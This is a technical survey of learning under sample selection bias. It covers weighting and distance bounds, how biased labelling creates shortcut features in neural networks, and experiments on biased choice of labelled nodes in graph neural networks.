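The weights have no upper limit if training cases become increasingly rare in some direction. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri proved that learning still succeeds if the second moment of the weights is finite, though the error in their simplest bound then shrinks as n^(−3/8) instead of n^(−1/2). They illustrated this with points in a plane, drawn from bell-shaped distributions. When the training distributions were 0.75 times as wide as the target distributions, the second moment was finite and a weighted classifier learned quickly. When they were 0.3 times as wide, the second moment was infinite and the error was still close to 50% after 5,000 examples. In a sample like that, a few remote points get very large weights and almost entirely determine the model.

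In practice the modeller usually has to estimate the weights. Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008), in *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory*, analysed a simple method that counts how often each kind of case appears in the whole pool and how often it has a label. The extra error from using these estimates is at most proportional to

$$\frac{b^2}{\sqrt{n_0}}$$

leaving out a slowly growing logarithm. Here b is the largest inverse of a selection probability, true or estimated, and n₀ is the number of times the rarest kind of training example appears in the pool.

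Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants, 500 in each group, and labels for 100 of them. At e = 0.5, every applicant has a 10% chance of a label, so b is about 10. At e = 0.9, the chance in group B is 2% and b is about 50, which makes the bound 25 times as large. The proof covers methods, such as support vector regression, whose predictions can change only slightly when the weights change slightly. It assumes overlap and does not cover neural networks.

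Experiments by Cortes and colleagues suggest that having to estimate the weights raises the error by a tolerable amount. On nine regression data sets with artificial selection, the true weights always reduced the error, and weights estimated by counting within clusters of similar cases always reduced it somewhat too. For a data set on the age of abalone, a shellfish, the normalised error was 0.654 without weights, 0.623 with estimated weights and 0.551 with true ones. However, the researchers had picked the selection rules for which the true weights helped most.

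Another family of bounds measures the distance between the two distributions and does without weights. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, trace it to work by Ben-David and colleagues, whose 2010 bound for yes-or-no labels has the form

$$\text{target error} \le \text{training error} + D + \lambda$$

Any two models that the learner could choose will disagree on some fraction of training cases and some fraction of target cases. D is the largest difference between those two fractions across all such pairs. The other term, λ, is the lowest sum of training and target error that any single model can achieve.

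In the two-group case, D = e − ½ if some pair of models agrees on all of A and disagrees on all of B. The exact gap was (e − ½)(r_B − r_A), so the bound replaces the difference between the group errors with its worst possible value, 1. If one model can get both groups right, λ is zero, and at e = 0.9 the bound allows a gap of 0.40, while the gap in the table is 0.08. At e = 0.99 it allows 0.49 and the gap is 0.44. The bound is loose for moderate selection and nearly exact once the model gets almost all of B wrong.

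The modeller can estimate D from unlabelled cases but needs target labels to estimate λ, which can contain all the harm. If A and B look the same to the model but have opposite labels, no model can treat them differently, so D is zero and the whole problem is in λ.

### When overlap weakens and fails

In the two-group model, selection changes how many labels a given accuracy requires, but the error still falls as one over the square root of n. Selection can also make the error fall more slowly as n grows. Suppose that x is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in the target, that the label is a function of x with bounded slope, plus noise, and that the model predicts from the average of nearby training cases. With an unbiased sample and the best choice of neighbourhood, the squared error falls as n^(−2/3). If the density of training cases is instead proportional to x³, so that few lie near x = 0,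 it falls only as n^(−1/2). Cutting the squared error to a tenth then takes 100 times as many labels instead of 32 times. The second moment of the weights is infinite in this example, so the effective sample size is zero, but the unweighted model's error still falls as n grows.

*A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift* (2026) derives the best achievable rates for problems of this kind when the modeller also has some labels from the target. The rate depends on the sizes of the two samples, the smoothness of the true function and how thinly the training distribution covers the target. Outside one range of sample sizes, combining the samples gives essentially no better rate than using only the more useful one.

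Several biased samples can make up for one another's gaps. Laforgue and Clémençon (2019), in *On Statistical Learning from Biased Training Samples*, proved that the error falls at the same rate as without selection if the samples together cover the whole target, the modeller knows how each was selected, and the samples form a chain in which neighbours overlap. If one lender accepts credit scores above 600 and another accepts scores below 640, the modeller can use the applicants between 600 and 640 to scale one lender's records against the other's. The error itself can still differ from the error without selection, as the case of e = 0.9 shows.

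With e = 1 there are no labels from B, and the effective sample size is zero. Two worlds could be identical except that every yes-or-no label in B is reversed. A learner gets the same training data in both worlds, so it makes the same predictions, and each prediction about a member of B is wrong in exactly one of them. Its error rates on B in the two worlds therefore add up to 1. However many labels it has from A, in at least one world it gets half or more of B wrong, which is at least a quarter of the target population.

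Chen and Xia prove that where the training distribution has no cases, it is consistent with any probability of the label given the features. Only an assumption about extrapolation can narrow the range. For example, LendingClub's minimum score is 660. If the risk of default changes by at most 0.2 percentage points per point of score, other things being equal, an applicant with a score of 610 has a risk within 10 percentage points of that of a similar applicant at 660, which may be good enough to act on. At 460, the range is 40 percentage points either way. It is impossible to tell from the loans alone whether the assumption holds below 660.

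### Measuring the size of a shift

The strength of selection has no single natural scale. Federici, Tomioka and Forré (2021), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts*, measure it by mutual information, the average number of bits that a case's features and label reveal about whether it was selected. The total splits exactly into covariate shift and concept shift:

$$I(x, y; s) = I(x; s) + I(y; s \mid x)$$

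In the earlier example of two coins, where tails–tails is never recorded, the total shift is 0.81 bits, of which 0.31 are covariate shift and 0.50 are concept shift. Federici and colleagues proved that concept shift sets a minimum for the sum of a model's errors on selected and unselected cases, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For the coins, this minimum is 0.67 bits, so a model that fits the recorded pairs perfectly has an error of at least 0.67 bits on the unrecorded pairs.

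How fast a shift grows depends on the measure used. The next table applies three of the measures to the lender with 1,000 applicants and 100 labels, assuming that the group is the only feature and that selection depends only on the group.

| Share from A (e) | Distance D | Mutual information (bits) | Second moment of weights | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.141 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.013 | 1.19 | 0.151 |
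| 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.031 | 1.56 | 0.168 |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.058 | 2.78 | 0.211 |
| 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.100 | 25.25 | 0.550 |

The target error grows by a factor of 2.6 between e = 0.9 and e = 0.99. D rises by less than a quarter and the mutual information by about 70%, so both understate the increase. The second moment grows ninefold, and its square root, which enters the bound, triples. The square root tracks the error best of the three here, but it would be the same for red and green digits, where the mix made almost no difference.

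Chen and Xia's own measure still works when overlap fails. It matches training cases to target cases so that the average distance between matched cases is small. That distance is the covariate shift, and the average difference between the labels of matched cases is the concept shift. Target error is at most the training error plus the two shifts, each multiplied by a constant that limits how abruptly the loss can change. The bound therefore requires a smoothness assumption, like the one about credit scores.

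For a model trained on 60 families of enzymes and tested on 120 others, the estimated bounds were mostly just above the actual errors, and concept shift was the main cause of failure. On pictures of objects in different artistic styles, the bound was much too high but rose and fell with the error. Estimating concept shift requires labels from the target data, so a lender that has only the application forms of the people it rejected can compute the covariate shift but not the bound.

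## Why flexible neural networks still learn shortcuts

Selection distorts the fit of a straight line to a curve because no straight line can match the curve. Neural networks often do badly on groups that selection has left with only a few labels, even though a large network can match almost any curve.

The reassuring results for correct models assume unlimited data or a training loss with a single minimum. But when a large network is trained on a few thousand examples, many settings of its parameters fit every training label. Some encode the true rule, while others combine a shortcut (a rule based on a spurious correlation) with memorised answers for the training examples that the shortcut gets wrong. Both kinds fit the labels equally well, so which kind the network learns depends on the training method and on how many exceptions to the shortcut the sample contains.

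### How selection creates a shortcut

Suppose a model has to tell cows from camels, and in the target population both animals stand on grass as often as on sand. Someone labels 95% of the photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand, but only 5% of the others. The background then matches the animal in 95% of the labelled photographs. A model that used only the background would misclassify about 50 of every 1,000 labelled photographs, so its error would be 5% on the training distribution and 50% on the target.

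If the animal's shape always determines the label, P(y|x) is 0 or 1 for every photograph, selected or not. The shift is therefore covariate shift with overlap, even though selection here depends on both the label and the background. A network that recognised the shapes would make no errors on either distribution.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) includes an experiment with no overlap, which keeps only the positive restaurant reviews that mention ambiance and the negative ones that do not. Every review and label is genuine, but a model trained on the remaining 4,038 reviews learns to predict a positive label whenever "ambiance" appears. Jiang and Teney (2025), in *OOD-Chameleon*, also create spurious correlations purely by resampling existing data. They measure a correlation's strength as the share of training examples in which the label and the other attribute agree,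 so 0.5 means no correlation and the cow photographs score 0.95.

Using the background is not always a mistake. Li, Deng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Should Bias be Eliminated?* that people also rely on it when they can't make out the animal. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that some reliance on a spurious feature can reduce error on the training distribution.

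### Why the widest margin uses the background

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, asked why models use the background even when they don't need it to predict the label. They studied tasks in which the animal's shape determines the label and looks the same in training and testing. The tasks have only two backgrounds, and among images with the same label, the background is independent of the shape. The model receives shape and background as separate inputs.

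The simplest such task has one number for the shape (+1 for a cow, −1 for a camel) and one for the background (+1 for grass, −1 for sand). A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and outputs "cow" if the total is positive. Its margin is the distance from its boundary to the nearest training example. If a linear boundary can separate the data, gradient descent, the usual training method, moves towards the widest-margin classifier when it runs long enough. For these four kinds of photograph, that classifier gives the background a weight of zero, even if 99% of the cows are on grass, because its boundary depends on where the examples lie, not on how many there are at each point.

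Real cows vary, however, and a large group is likely to include harder cases than a small one. Suppose every cow has a shape score of at least 0.5 and every camel a score of −0.5 or below, so that shape alone is always enough. The many labelled cows on grass include some that score 0.5, but the few labelled cows on sand happen to be clearer. Camels follow the same pattern in reverse. The widest-margin classifier has the smallest weights that give every training example a total of at least 1 in the right direction:

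| Lowest score among labelled cows on sand | Weight on shape | Weight on background | Margin | Cows on sand it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0 | 0.50 | None |
| 1.0 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.73 | None |
| 2.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.06 | Those scoring below 1 |
| 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.12 | Those scoring below 2 |

Training error is zero in every row. The background lets the classifier correctly classify the difficult cows on grass with a smaller weight on shape, which widens the margin. The smaller weight lowers accuracy on difficult cows on sand, which are absent from the training set.

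Nagarajan and colleagues call this a geometric skew. They compare two quantities: W_all, the size of the smallest weights that classify every training example using shape alone, and W_min, the same for the minority examples, whose background contradicts their label. If the weight on the background is v, the shape weights must overcome it on the minority examples, so their size is at least (1 + v)W_min. The total size cannot exceed W_all, because using shape alone is always an option. It follows that

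$$v \le \frac{W_{\text{all}}}{W_{\text{min}}} - 1$$

If the minority examples are as hard to classify as the whole set, v is zero. If classifying by shape alone requires very large weights and classifying the minority examples requires comparatively small ones, v approaches 1.

The argument depends on W growing with the number of examples. Nagarajan and colleagues found that it does for handwritten digits and small photographs, and guessed that this is because larger samples contain harder cases. They then trained maximum-margin classifiers to separate low digits from high ones, with an added colour feature. Accuracy on digits with the colours reversed fell steadily as the share of training examples whose colour matched their label rose from 50% to 100%.

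Similar harm can occur in a neural network even if the under-selected feature is uncorrelated with the label. In another of their experiments, most of the training pictures of cats and dogs had a blue tint and a minority had a green one, regardless of the animal. When every test picture had the green tint, accuracy fell by at least about 20 percentage points. They traced the failure to a less visible correlation between the label and part of the difference between two colour channels.

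### Why gradient descent is slow to correct the mistake

Gradient descent reaches the widest-margin classifier after unlimited training. Nagarajan and colleagues found a second problem, which they call a statistical skew, that arises before that point and affects even the four-point task.

Gradient descent starts with weights near zero and adjusts them to reduce the loss. At first every example has the same influence, so if the background agrees with the label in a fraction p of the training examples, the weight on the background grows 2p − 1 times as fast as the weight on the animal. For the cow photographs, p = 0.95, so the ratio is 0.9. Once the model classifies most examples confidently, their influence shrinks and the weights change slowly.

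With an exponential loss and very small steps, the weights on the animal (a) and the background (b) after training time t have an exact formula:

$$a = \tfrac12 \ln\big[(1+2pt)(1+2(1-p)t)\big], \qquad b = \tfrac12 \ln\frac{1+2pt}{1+2(1-p)t}$$

At p = 0.95, the ratio b/a falls from 0.90 at the start to 0.62 at t = 10, 0.24 at t = 1,000 and 0.11 at t = 1,000,000. At p = 0.99, it is still 0.43 at t = 1,000. The model never unlearns the background. At p = 0.95, the background weight b levels off at 1.47, and the ratio keeps falling only because the animal weight a continues to grow logarithmically. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that the ratio falls in proportion to 1/ln t in every task of this type without a geometric skew, and that it falls more slowly when p is higher.

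The four-point model still classifies its own four points correctly. A cow on sand goes wrong only if its shape is much less distinct than usual, or if the background is stronger than in training. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition that includes the strength of each feature. If the core feature has strength β_c, the spurious one has strength β_s, and they agree in a share α of the examples, the shortcut dominates early learning when

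$$\beta_s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c$$

The background needs to be only about 11% stronger than the animal at α = 0.95, but five times as strong at α = 0.6. In simulations with a linear model, what the model learned changed where the condition predicted.

Nagarajan and colleagues had to remove the geometric effect to test the statistical one in neural networks. They made two copies of a set of images, with an added feature that agreed with the label in the first copy and disagreed in the second. They then duplicated the first copy until it outnumbered the second by ten to one. This didn't change the geometry, because duplicates lie exactly where the originals do. Networks trained on the unbalanced set relied more on the added feature than networks trained on the balanced set, for both digits and photographs.

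### Why larger models memorise the exceptions

In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied overparameterised models, which are larger than needed to fit every training label. One task was to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with very few blond men. The other was to tell waterbirds from landbirds in Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures in which most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. The researchers divided each data set into four groups by label and spurious attribute (gender in CelebA, background in Waterbirds), and recorded the error in the group where the model did worst.

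The CelebA experiment varied the width of a neural network from 1 to 96. The Waterbirds experiment passed the images through a fixed, pretrained network and varied the number of random features in a logistic regression from 1 to 10,000. A simulation used data in which 90% of the examples belonged to the majority groups, where the spurious attribute matches the label. All three reweighted the training examples so that each group counted equally.

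| Data | Worst-group error, best small model | Worst-group error, large models with no training error |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | Over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |
| Simulation | 28.5% | About 55% |

Larger models had lower average error in every case. The large models classified the rarest training examples perfectly but did worst on new examples of the same kind, so they had memorised those examples instead of learning a rule that covered them.

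Increasing model size made spurious correlations worse only with reweighting, though the title of Sagawa and colleagues' paper suggests a more general effect. Without reweighting, the worst-group error was above 50% on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds at every model size. Reweighting helped small models, but most of that benefit disappeared in large ones.

In the simulation, increasing model size did more harm as the majority fraction rose. When the fraction was 50%, large models did better on the worst group than any small model. Size did harm only if the spurious features were also at least as informative as the core features, and replacing the spurious features with noise removed the harm.

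Sagawa and colleagues think large models tend towards solutions that require less memorisation. A rough count for their simulation shows how this could favour shortcuts. At the noise level they chose, the average of the core features points to the wrong label for about 16% of examples, so a model that used only those features would have to memorise about 480 of the 3,000 training examples. A model that used the spurious features would have to memorise little more than the minority, which is 300 examples when the majority fraction is 90%. When the majority fraction is 80%, the minority is 600 examples, and the shortcut no longer reduces memorisation.

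A proof for linear models shows that the widest-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights, relies on the shortcut if the minority is small enough. This is because the classifier must memorise the minority examples that the shortcut gets wrong, and memorising each one adds to the size of the weights. Under the proof's conditions the worst-group error is at least two thirds, but those conditions are extreme, with at least 2,000 majority examples for each minority one. Better evidence comes from an experiment that discarded majority examples until the groups were equal in size. Larger models then did better on the worst group as well as on average.

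### The preference for simple features

In the tasks that Nagarajan and colleagues designed, the shape was as easy to use as the background. Real shortcuts are often simpler than the true rule, which is another reason networks learn them.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues. They joined pairs of images so that a handwritten 0 always appeared with a car and a handwritten 1 always appeared with a truck. Either half was enough to identify the class. Networks of every size they tried used only the digit, and even large changes to the vehicle did not affect their answers. Regularisation, adversarial training and combining several networks did not change this.

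LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, worked out how a small network with one hidden layer learns a shortcut. Each input is a list of +1s and −1s. The label depends on whether the first two entries differ, so neither entry predicts it alone. The third entry agrees with the label in most examples, and the remaining entries are random. During training, the network's weights on the third entry grow exponentially. The network soon classifies most examples confidently using that entry. Those examples then have little influence on training, and the network stops making much progress on the true rule.

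They proved that accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority as the inputs get longer, even when there is enough data to learn the true rule without the third entry. The proof assumes that the minority's share shrinks towards zero. If the share stays fixed, their preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns the true rule but also keeps the shortcut.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a way to estimate how much data that takes. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. The total length, in bits, is

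$$L + N \cdot D$$

where L is the length of the rule, N is the number of labels, and D is the average number of extra bits needed to correct the rule's prediction for each label. A simple shortcut has a small L and a larger D, so it gives the shorter description only when N is small.

Suppose the true rule is always right and takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut. If the shortcut is right for 90% of the training examples, D is 0.47 bits and the true rule gives the shorter total description after about 2,100 labels. If stronger selection makes the shortcut right for 99% of the examples, D is 0.08 bits and this takes about 12,400 labels.

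Marty and colleagues tested the theory on coloured digits, varying how reliable and how complicated the features were. The predicted and observed sample sizes at which networks switched features had a correlation of 0.976. This is less surprising than it looks, because they estimated L from how quickly a network learns each feature. They also found that more data can do harm. Each image carried one of many watermarks, which were complicated to learn and predicted the label only in the training environments. Networks relied on the digits at moderate sample sizes, but switched to the watermarks once they had enough data to learn them.

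Networks prefer some shortcuts more strongly than others. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that networks relied almost exclusively on very simple cues such as background brightness. Accuracy in the worst group was below 10% in several of its tests, though weaker correlations did less damage.

The training method also affects whether a network learns a shortcut. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares ordinary stochastic gradient descent with Muon, a newer optimiser that makes networks learn different features at more even rates. The networks classified digits in images that also contained a spurious pixel. Those trained with gradient descent did better than those trained with Muon when the pixel was faint, because they learned mostly from the digit, but worse when it was bright, because they learned mostly from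 the pixel.

*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) compares standard classifiers with generative ones, which have a different training objective. A standard classifier can stop learning once a shortcut predicts most labels. A generative classifier learns what the images in each class look like, then picks the class under which a new image is most probable. In the Waterbirds dataset, where most waterbirds appear against water, it therefore has to model the bird as well as the water. When both kinds were trained from scratch, accuracy in the worst group of Waterbirds was 79.4% for the generative classifier and 32.2% for the standard one. On CelebA, the figures were 69.4% and 50.5%. The two kinds also had different architectures, so the objective may not account for the whole difference.

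### Whether size and pretraining help

Pretraining exposes a network to other data before it trains on the selected labels. Under the theory of Marty and colleagues, this should make the true rule easier to learn, so the network stops relying on the shortcut sooner. This fits the finding of Alloula and colleagues that the mix of groups matters more for networks trained from scratch.

*The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021) tested model size and pretraining together, without reweighting the training examples. Increasing model size almost never reduced performance on the worst group. Pretrained models did much better than those trained from scratch, and larger pretrained models did better still on Waterbirds and on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. Sagawa and colleagues found that larger models did worse only when they reweighted the examples, so the two results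 are consistent.

More recent evidence gives less support to the idea that larger models avoid shortcuts. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 public models that match images to text, with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. The models were not trained on the test tasks, so any shortcuts came from the web data used in pretraining. One test, UrbanCars, uses composite pictures of city and country cars, in which a model has to ignore two misleading cues at once, the background and a nearby object such as a traffic light or a cow. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 would mean that the larger model or data set always did better.

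| Test | Correlation with model size | Correlation with amount of training data |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, overall accuracy | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| CelebA, worst group | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| UrbanCars, worst group | 0.05 | 0.41 |

Larger models are often trained on more data, so Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in size. The larger model did better on ImageNet in 25 of 26 comparisons, but did better on the worst group of CelebA in only 10. On the worst group of UrbanCars, it did better in 12 and worse in 13. Its accuracy on that group was 4.2 percentage points lower on average, but the results were so evenly split that they are better evidence that size gives no reliable benefit than that it does harm.

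The choice of training data seemed to matter more. Models trained on a carefully filtered collection of about two billion images averaged 78.7% accuracy on the worst group of UrbanCars, against 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues credit the filtering alone, although the two sets of models also differed in architecture.

Language models show a similar pattern. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) varied the strength of spurious correlations in the training data of models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters. Stronger correlations made the models worse at recalling facts about individuals and less likely to indicate when they had no information about someone. Increasing model size did not reduce these effects.

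A pretrained model can also learn a new shortcut from the selected labels. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, fine-tuned three language models on four classification tasks and found that the models learned shortcuts along with the task. On CivilComments, a set of online comments, removing the smaller components of the weight change from fine-tuning cut the accuracy gap between groups by up to a factor of five and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. The original model and most of what it had learned about the task therefore did not depend on the shortcut.

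Fine-tuning on the right examples can reduce a model's reliance on shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two models that answer questions about images, with 7 and 11 billion parameters, on examples in which a familiar shortcut gives the wrong answer. The more kinds of shortcut the examples covered, the better both models did on kinds they had not seen. But their accuracy on ordinary questions fell, possibly because they had learned a new shortcut of avoiding the obvious answer.

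## Experiments on graphs with biased choices of labelled nodes

In a citation network, the nodes are papers, the links are citations, and the features record which words each paper contains. The graph convolutional network (GCN), the standard basic graph neural network, replaces each paper's features with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours', multiplies the result by learned weights and applies a simple non-linear function. A two-layer network does this twice, so its prediction for a paper depends on papers up to two citations away. The training example for a labelled paper therefore includes the features of its whole neighbourhood. If someone prefers to label papers that cite other fields, the network trains mostly on averages that mix fields, but it must also classify papers whose neighbours all belong to one field.

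### Papers whose neighbours have other labels

Fan and colleagues, in their 2022 paper on label selection bias, imposed this preference on three citation networks: Cora (2,708 papers in seven subjects), Citeseer (3,327 in six) and PubMed (19,717 in three). For each paper, they calculated the share of its neighbours with a different label. Papers at or above the average share, called discordant here, entered the labelled set with probability ε, and the others with probability 1 − ε. They set ε to 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, which made discordant papers 2.3, 4 or 9 times as likely to be labelled as the others. If a quarter of all papers were discordant, they would make up 44%, 57% or 75% of the labelled set.

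Each labelled set had 20 papers per subject, so the number of labels and the mix of subjects did not change with ε. For comparison, Fan and colleagues also trained on randomly chosen papers. They removed the test papers from the graph during training and restored them for testing. The table gives average accuracy over ten runs with different random seeds. GAT, the graph attention network, learns how much weight to give each neighbour. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a neural network that uses only a paper's own words.

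| Network and model | Random labels | ε = 0.7 | ε = 0.8 | ε = 0.9 | Total loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GCN | 79.1% | 78.5% | 77.8% | 74.2% | 4.9 |
| Cora, GAT | 81.0% | 80.7% | 80.2% | 75.8% | 5.2 |
| Cora, MLP | 53.0% | 56.2% | 52.0% | 50.9% | 2.1 |
| Citeseer, GCN | 70.8% | 67.9% | 59.5% | 55.5% | 15.2 |
| Citeseer, GAT | 72.2% | 70.3% | 66.8% | 64.8% | 7.5 |
| Citeseer, MLP | 54.4% | 45.3% | 37.6% | 38.9% | 15.5 |
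| PubMed, GCN | 78.5% | 76.7% | 75.5% | 72.5% | 6.0 |
| PubMed, GAT | 77.1% | 76.7% | 75.8% | 70.7% | 6.5 |
| PubMed, MLP | 69.1% | 68.5% | 66.2% | 63.8% | 5.4 |

Fan and colleagues tested nine existing models, and on every network all nine did worse at ε = 0.9 than with random labels. But in six of the 27 combinations of model and network, accuracy did not fall at every step. The MLP improved at ε = 0.7 on Cora and between 0.8 and 0.9 on Citeseer. A simplified GCN called SGC did slightly better at ε = 0.7 than with random labels on Cora and PubMed. Two versions of GNM, a method designed to correct for selection, each improved once between 0.7 and 0.8.

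On Cora and PubMed, about half or more of the loss for GCN and GAT came between ε = 0.8 and ε = 0.9, although the step from random choice (ε = 0.5) to 0.7 is twice as large. The earlier calculation with two groups and 100 labels showed the same pattern. On Citeseer, the biggest drop came between 0.7 and 0.8.

GCN's 15-point loss on Citeseer is the largest of any graph neural network; the others lost 7.5 to 13.1 points there. The MLP lost just as much as GCN even though it doesn't use neighbours, so a biased mix of neighbours cannot be the whole explanation. Fan and colleagues do not explain why the losses were so much larger on Citeseer. Papers that cite other subjects may also use words less typical of their own. Citeseer has the fewest citations per paper (1.4, against 2.0 in Cora and 2.2 in PubMed), so averaging over neighbours may compensate less for unusual wording there.

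The selection rule also uses the labels, because whether a paper is discordant depends on its own subject. Suppose that vision and machine learning are equally common subjects, and that 90% of the papers with mostly vision neighbours are vision papers, while the other 10% are discordant. Among the labelled papers with mostly vision neighbours, the share of vision papers would be 79% at ε = 0.7, 69% at 0.8 and 50% at 0.9. At ε = 0.9, the neighbours' subject would not help predict a paper's subject in the training data, though it would still predict it correctly 90% of the time in the target population.

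That is concept shift, and a more flexible network would learn the same wrong relation. Fan and colleagues' derivation assumes that the useful features predict the label the same way in training and testing, but their rule breaks that assumption wherever the neighbours' subjects are useful. An annotator also could not apply the rule in practice, because it requires every paper's label before labelling begins.

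A further experiment by Fan and colleagues, on what they call "small sample selection bias", is weaker evidence. It uses NELL, a knowledge graph with 65,755 nodes in 210 classes. They treat fewer labels as heavier bias, reasoning that a few nodes can easily differ from the rest of a large graph. GCN's accuracy was 76.2% with up to ten labels per class, 70.3% with up to five and 44.2% with one. But they did not make some kinds of node more likely than others to get a label, and the number of labels fell by up to a factor of ten, so a shortage of data could explain the whole drop in accuracy.

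### Labels clustered around a few nodes

Zhu, Ponomareva and colleagues (2021), in *Shift-Robust GNNs*, studied labels that come from only a few parts of a graph. One of their motivating cases is detecting spam and abuse, where often fewer than one account in 100 is abusive. Labelling accounts at random would find very few abusers, so analysts choose which accounts to label by rules of thumb or expert judgement, and these accounts tend to have things in common.

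To imitate this, Zhu and colleagues picked a random seed node and ranked the nodes around it by personalised PageRank, which measures how often a random walk visits each node if it keeps restarting at the seed. They labelled the seed and the highly ranked nodes of the same class, then repeated the process with new seeds until each class had enough labels. For comparison, they trained a GCN on randomly chosen nodes. Besides the three citation networks, they used ogb-arxiv (169,343 papers) and Reddit (232,965 posts).

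| Network | Random labels | Clustered labels | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 80.8% | 67.6% | 13.2 |
| Citeseer | 70.3% | 62.7% | 7.6 |
| PubMed | 79.8% | 60.6% | 19.2 |
| ogb-arxiv, 1% labelled | 66.0% | 59.3% | 6.7 |
| ogb-arxiv, 5% labelled | 69.1% | 65.3% | 3.8 |
| Reddit, 1% labelled | 93.8% | 89.7% | 4.1 |
| Reddit, 5% labelled | 94.0% | 90.9% | 3.1 |

When the labelled nodes were chosen at random, GCN's results on the three citation networks had a standard deviation of 1.4 to 1.9 points, so losses of this size are not plausibly due to chance. Fan and colleagues don't report a standard deviation. If their runs varied as much, the average of ten runs would have a standard error of about half a point, and GCN's first drop on Cora, from 79.1% to 78.5%, could easily be due to chance.

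Citeseer lost the most when the labelled papers were discordant, but the least of the three citation networks when they were clustered. A network's vulnerability therefore depends on the kind of selection, and a single ranking of data sets by fragility would be misleading.

Zhu and colleagues also report losses for other models, such as 22.4 points for GAT on Cora. But they measure these against the accuracy of a GCN trained on randomly chosen nodes, so the figures mix the effect of selection with differences between models. They compare one other model, DGI, with its own accuracy when trained on randomly chosen nodes. DGI first learns a description of every node from the whole graph, without using labels, and then fits a simple classifier to the labelled nodes. Biased selection lowered its accuracy by 8.9 points on Cora, 8.2 on Citeseer and 19.6 on PubMed. Learning from the whole graph first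 did not prevent the loss, and on PubMed it did not reduce it.

To relate accuracy to the size of the shift, they drew 100 biased training sets for each citation network. They measured each shift by the central moment discrepancy, which compares the average, spread and higher moments of two distributions. They used it to compare the model's internal representations of the labelled nodes with those of the whole graph. Accuracy fell as the discrepancy rose.

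The discrepancy is a less reliable guide to accuracy when the network changes. In an appendix, Zhu and colleagues added layers to the GCN, and the discrepancy grew dramatically, but accuracy on PubMed still improved with depth as long as there were fewer than four hidden layers. They also varied the restart probability of the random walk, which changes how the labels cluster, and the effect on accuracy differed between networks. Unlike Fan and colleagues' ε, the restart probability cannot be used to set the strength of the bias.

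*Position-aware Structure Learning for Graph Topology-imbalance by Relieving Under-reaching and Over-squashing* (2022) gives a possible reason why clustering hurts. A labelled node's influence decays with distance, so nodes far from any label receive little guidance. *Exploring Topological Bias in Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks* (2025) reports a related pattern in two networks with several types of node. The differences in accuracy between nodes shrank as the share of labelled nodes rose, which the paper attributes to the average node being closer to a label.

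This fits the smaller losses on ogb-arxiv and Reddit when 5% of the nodes had labels instead of 1%. It does not show that large graphs are generally less vulnerable to biased labelling. Even 1% of ogb-arxiv is about 1,700 labels, and ogb-arxiv and Reddit also differ from the citation networks in their features, classes and link density.

### Shift or poorer training examples?

In both experiments, some choices of which nodes to label lead to worse predictions than random choices. This doesn't establish that a difference between the training and target distributions is the cause, because the network may also learn less from each label on the chosen nodes than from each label on random ones.

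Suppose vision papers score +1 on some measure of vocabulary and machine-learning papers score −1. A vision paper with four vision neighbours has an average score of +1 (counting its own). If two of the four neighbours are machine-learning papers, the average is only 0.2. The correct boundary between the subjects is zero in both cases, so with unlimited data a network could learn it from papers with either kind of neighbourhood. But the difference between the subjects' average scores is a fifth as large in the mixed neighbourhoods, so if the noise is the same, measuring it with the same relative precision takes about 25 times as many labels.

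Clustered labels can also be uninformative because papers that share most of their neighbours have almost the same average features. The tenth label in a cluster therefore adds little to the first nine.

To help separate the two explanations, a researcher could train one network on randomly chosen nodes and another on nodes chosen by the biased rule, then test both on unseen nodes of each kind. If the biased nodes are simply worse examples, the network trained on them should do worse on both test sets. If the mismatch between training and test nodes matters instead, that network should do better than the other on the biased test set, because it trained on similar nodes. Fan and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues tested only on the standard test nodes, not on nodes chosen by the biased rule.

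Adding more labels under the same biased rule would also help explain the drop in accuracy. If the network caught up with one trained on plenty of random labels, the original drop came from too little information, but if its accuracy levelled off below that, the network was learning a wrong relation. This check works better for discordant papers than for clustered ones, because adding clusters also covers more of the graph, which weakens the bias.

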